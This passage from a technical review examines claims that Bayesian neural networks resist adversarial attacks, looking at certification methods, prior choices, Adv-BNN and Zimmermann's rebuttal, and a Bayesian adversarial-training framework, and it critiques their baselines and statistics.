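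The settings for variational inference are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Under an independent Gaussian posterior, a box's probability is the product of one probability per weight. The MNIST experiment used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sample. That range holds at most 98.8% of one weight's distribution, and the network has 101,770 weights, so each box has a probability below $10^{-500}$. Even a box centred on the posterior mean would have to extend about 4.5 standard deviations either side to hold half of the posterior. Five boxes of the stated size cannot produce a lower bound above 0.5, so the calculation must have differed from the description. The variational certificates deserve caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

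HMC avoids the problem because its posterior is a finite list of samples. Each sample is a box of zero width, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the certificate covers exactly the predictor that averages those samples.

Wicker and colleagues compared HMC with variational inference on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using networks with one hidden layer of 125 units. HMC had the higher average lower bound, which they take as a sign of greater robustness. However, the prior variance was 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for variational inference, and the gap between HMC's upper and lower bounds reached 0.72 on some inputs. The experiment did not include a MAP network with either prior.

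### Guarantees from a sample of networks

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate probabilistic robustness without weight boxes. They draw a network from the posterior, run an existing verifier for ordinary networks on it, record whether it is safe, and repeat. The share of safe networks estimates $P_{\text{safe}}$. For the estimate to be within $e$ of the true value with probability at least $1-a$, it is enough to draw

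$$n>\frac{1}{2e^2}\log\frac2a$$

independent networks. With $e=a=0.075$, that is 292. A sequential rule stops earlier when nearly all or nearly none of the networks are safe, at roughly 180 samples or fewer.

Wicker and colleagues' bounds, if computed correctly, hold with certainty for the whole posterior. Cardelli and colleagues accept a 7.5% chance that their estimate is off by more than 0.075, but avoid the precision lost by enclosing the weights in boxes. Their guarantee assumes independent samples, which successive HMC samples usually are not. It also covers only the share of safe networks, not the averaged prediction.

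The verifier limited the scale of the experiments. On MNIST, the paper applied it only to networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, and allowed changes only to one small feature of each image. For all ten digits and for traffic signs, the paper replaced the verifier with two attacks, FGSM and PGD, so the statistical guarantee there covers how often the attack fails rather than how often a network is safe. The paper also attacked each sampled network separately, so the attacker could use a different perturbation for each one.

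Within these limits, the estimated robustness under Monte Carlo dropout dropped almost directly from 1 to 0 as the allowed change grew, as it would for a single network. Under HMC it declined gradually and stayed higher against strong attacks. But the HMC network was only about 87% accurate on MNIST, and the experiments included no point-estimate network.

### A narrower prior

If averaging alone does not make a network robust, the prior might. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, bound this constant for an averaged prediction. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$,

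$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{l=1}^D\mathbb E\,\lVert W_l\rVert\Big)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Under variational inference with independent Gaussians, a smaller prior variance lowers the bound. This reduction comes from the prior, not from averaging. The average norm of a random matrix is never smaller than the norm of its average, so the Bayesian network's bound is at least as large as that of a single network using the posterior mean weights.

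Blaas and Roberts trained small variational networks on 5,000 images and attacked them with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. They estimated the Lipschitz constant of the logits from pairs of test images, which can only underestimate it.

| Prior variance | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST Lipschitz estimate ($\ell_2$) | MNIST loss under attack | MNIST robust accuracy | Fashion-MNIST robust accuracy |
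|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 23.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 30.9% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 32.6 | 18.5 | 20.5% | 8.8% |

With a variance of 0.01, the network's output did not depend on its input. Among the networks that learned the task, a smaller variance always lowered the Lipschitz estimate, but robust accuracy on MNIST was highest at a variance of 1. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy stayed below 9% at every variance tested.

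Blaas and Roberts suggest that a narrow prior may also shrink the margin between the top two classes, which would offset the gain. They doubt this explanation because the loss under attack mostly fell with the Lipschitz constant. But the loss would also fall if the narrow prior only scaled the logits down, which doesn't change the predicted labels. If a two-class network misclassifies an image by a logit difference of 10, dividing the logits by ten cuts the loss from 10 to 1.3.

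### Priors that favour few connections

The shape of the prior may matter more than its width. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) divide a limited amount of prior variance among each hidden unit's incoming weights. Most weights end up close to zero and a few stay large. Such a prior could plausibly help against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which add up small effects over many inputs.

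Arnstad and colleagues compared two versions of this prior with a Gaussian and with the horseshoe, an established prior that also favours sparse weights. The networks had 16 hidden units, and their posteriors were sampled with a variant of HMC. The robustness test used a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases with 30 measurements each, with 114 cases held out. Following Cardelli and colleagues, they attacked each sampled network separately and recorded whether the attack changed the label in none of the samples (safe), some, or all (unsafe).

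| Prior | Clean accuracy | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 93.9% | 58.3% | 27.0% | 14.7% |
| Horseshoe | 96.5% | 58.3% | 39.5% | 2.2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 96.5% | 62.7% | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 96.5% | 76.1% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

The drop in unsafe outcomes is large for all three sparse priors. However, the only attack was FGSM, and the gap in clean accuracy is three patients. Nobody attacked the averaged prediction. There was also no MAP network with the same priors for comparison, so a sparse point-estimate network might do just as well.

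### Adversarial training with a posterior

Adversarial training reliably makes point-estimate networks more robust, so a Bayesian version needs to beat that baseline, not an undefended network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, modified the variational objective so that each training image contributes its worst case within the radius:

$$\max_q\;\sum_{n}\min_{\lVert\delta_n\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n+\delta_n,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

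Training alternates between using PGD to find a perturbation $\delta_n$ that fools the sampled networks on average and using gradient descent to adjust the means and standard deviations of the weights. In practice, Liu and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a factor of at most 1, which can weaken the prior. Under PGD attacks with a radius of 0.035 on CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy 14% higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

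Liu and colleagues' attack drew one new weight sample at each PGD step, so it followed a noisy gradient. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test on STL-10, another set of colour photographs, and averaged the gradient over many samples at every step. Zimmermann also tuned the adversarially trained point-estimate network better than they had. That network has only one gradient, so averaging does not apply to it.

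| Network | Clean | Radius 0.035, one sample | Radius 0.035, averaged | Radius 0.07, one sample | Radius 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the weaker attack, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy was 7 points above the baseline's at the smaller radius and 10 points above it at the larger one. Both leads disappeared under the attack that used averaged gradients. When training also used averaged gradients, the Bayesian network led by 0.6 and 2.6 points, though Zimmermann acknowledges that hyperparameters may explain the difference. Even these figures may overstate its robustness, because Zimmermann averaged the samples' loss gradients instead of attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.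 Adv-BNN still had clean accuracy 6 points above the baseline's, with about the same robust accuracy at the smaller radius. Zimmermann couldn't test the CIFAR-10 result because of problems in the published code, so the 14% gain hasn't been directly refuted, but it was measured with the weaker kind of attack.

Feng and colleagues also cite a defence by Doan and colleagues that combines Bayesian learning with a measure of information gain and has a proven bound on risk. The bound alone does not show that the defence is better than adversarial training of a single network. Showing that would require the same comparison as Zimmermann's, with a well-tuned baseline and an attack on the averaged prediction.

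### Training against uncertain attacks

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for one specific attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* instead treats the attack as uncertain and describes it by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ over altered inputs. The likelihood of a training label is then an average over possible attacks:

$$p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)=\int p(y_n\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x_n,\theta)\,dx'$$

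In the simplest version, the distribution is a one-step attack plus Gaussian noise. Other versions mix several attack objectives or train a second network to generate the perturbations. The table gives accuracies on MNIST under a 50-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.

| Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with noise, half the inputs clean | 96% | 67% |
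| Mixture of noisy attacks and noisy clean images | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned network, half the inputs clean | 96% | 60% |
| Comparison with stored training images | 89% | 81% |

The gains over the undefended network are large, but every network in the table is Bayesian, including the one labelled adversarial training, so the experiment cannot show that a posterior improves robustness. The adversarial training baseline is also weak, because it was trained on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues used PGD. It lost 9 points of clean accuracy even though half of its training inputs were clean. The network in the third row was trained in nearly the same way, with added noise, and lost no clean accuracy, so poor tuning of the baseline may account for part of the 53-point gap between them.

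The method in the last row leaves training unchanged. Instead, at test time, it averages the network's predictions on stored clean images, weighting each by how likely that image was to have become the input under attack. This resembles nearest-neighbour classification, and a point-estimate network could also use it. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for a normal prediction.

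Standard adversarial training is the special case of this framework with a single worst-case attack and a single weight setting. The missing control is a network trained on the same noisy attacks but with MAP weights instead of the posterior, which would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the posterior. If that network also reached about 70% under PGD, the gain would come from the training inputs and not from averaging over weights.
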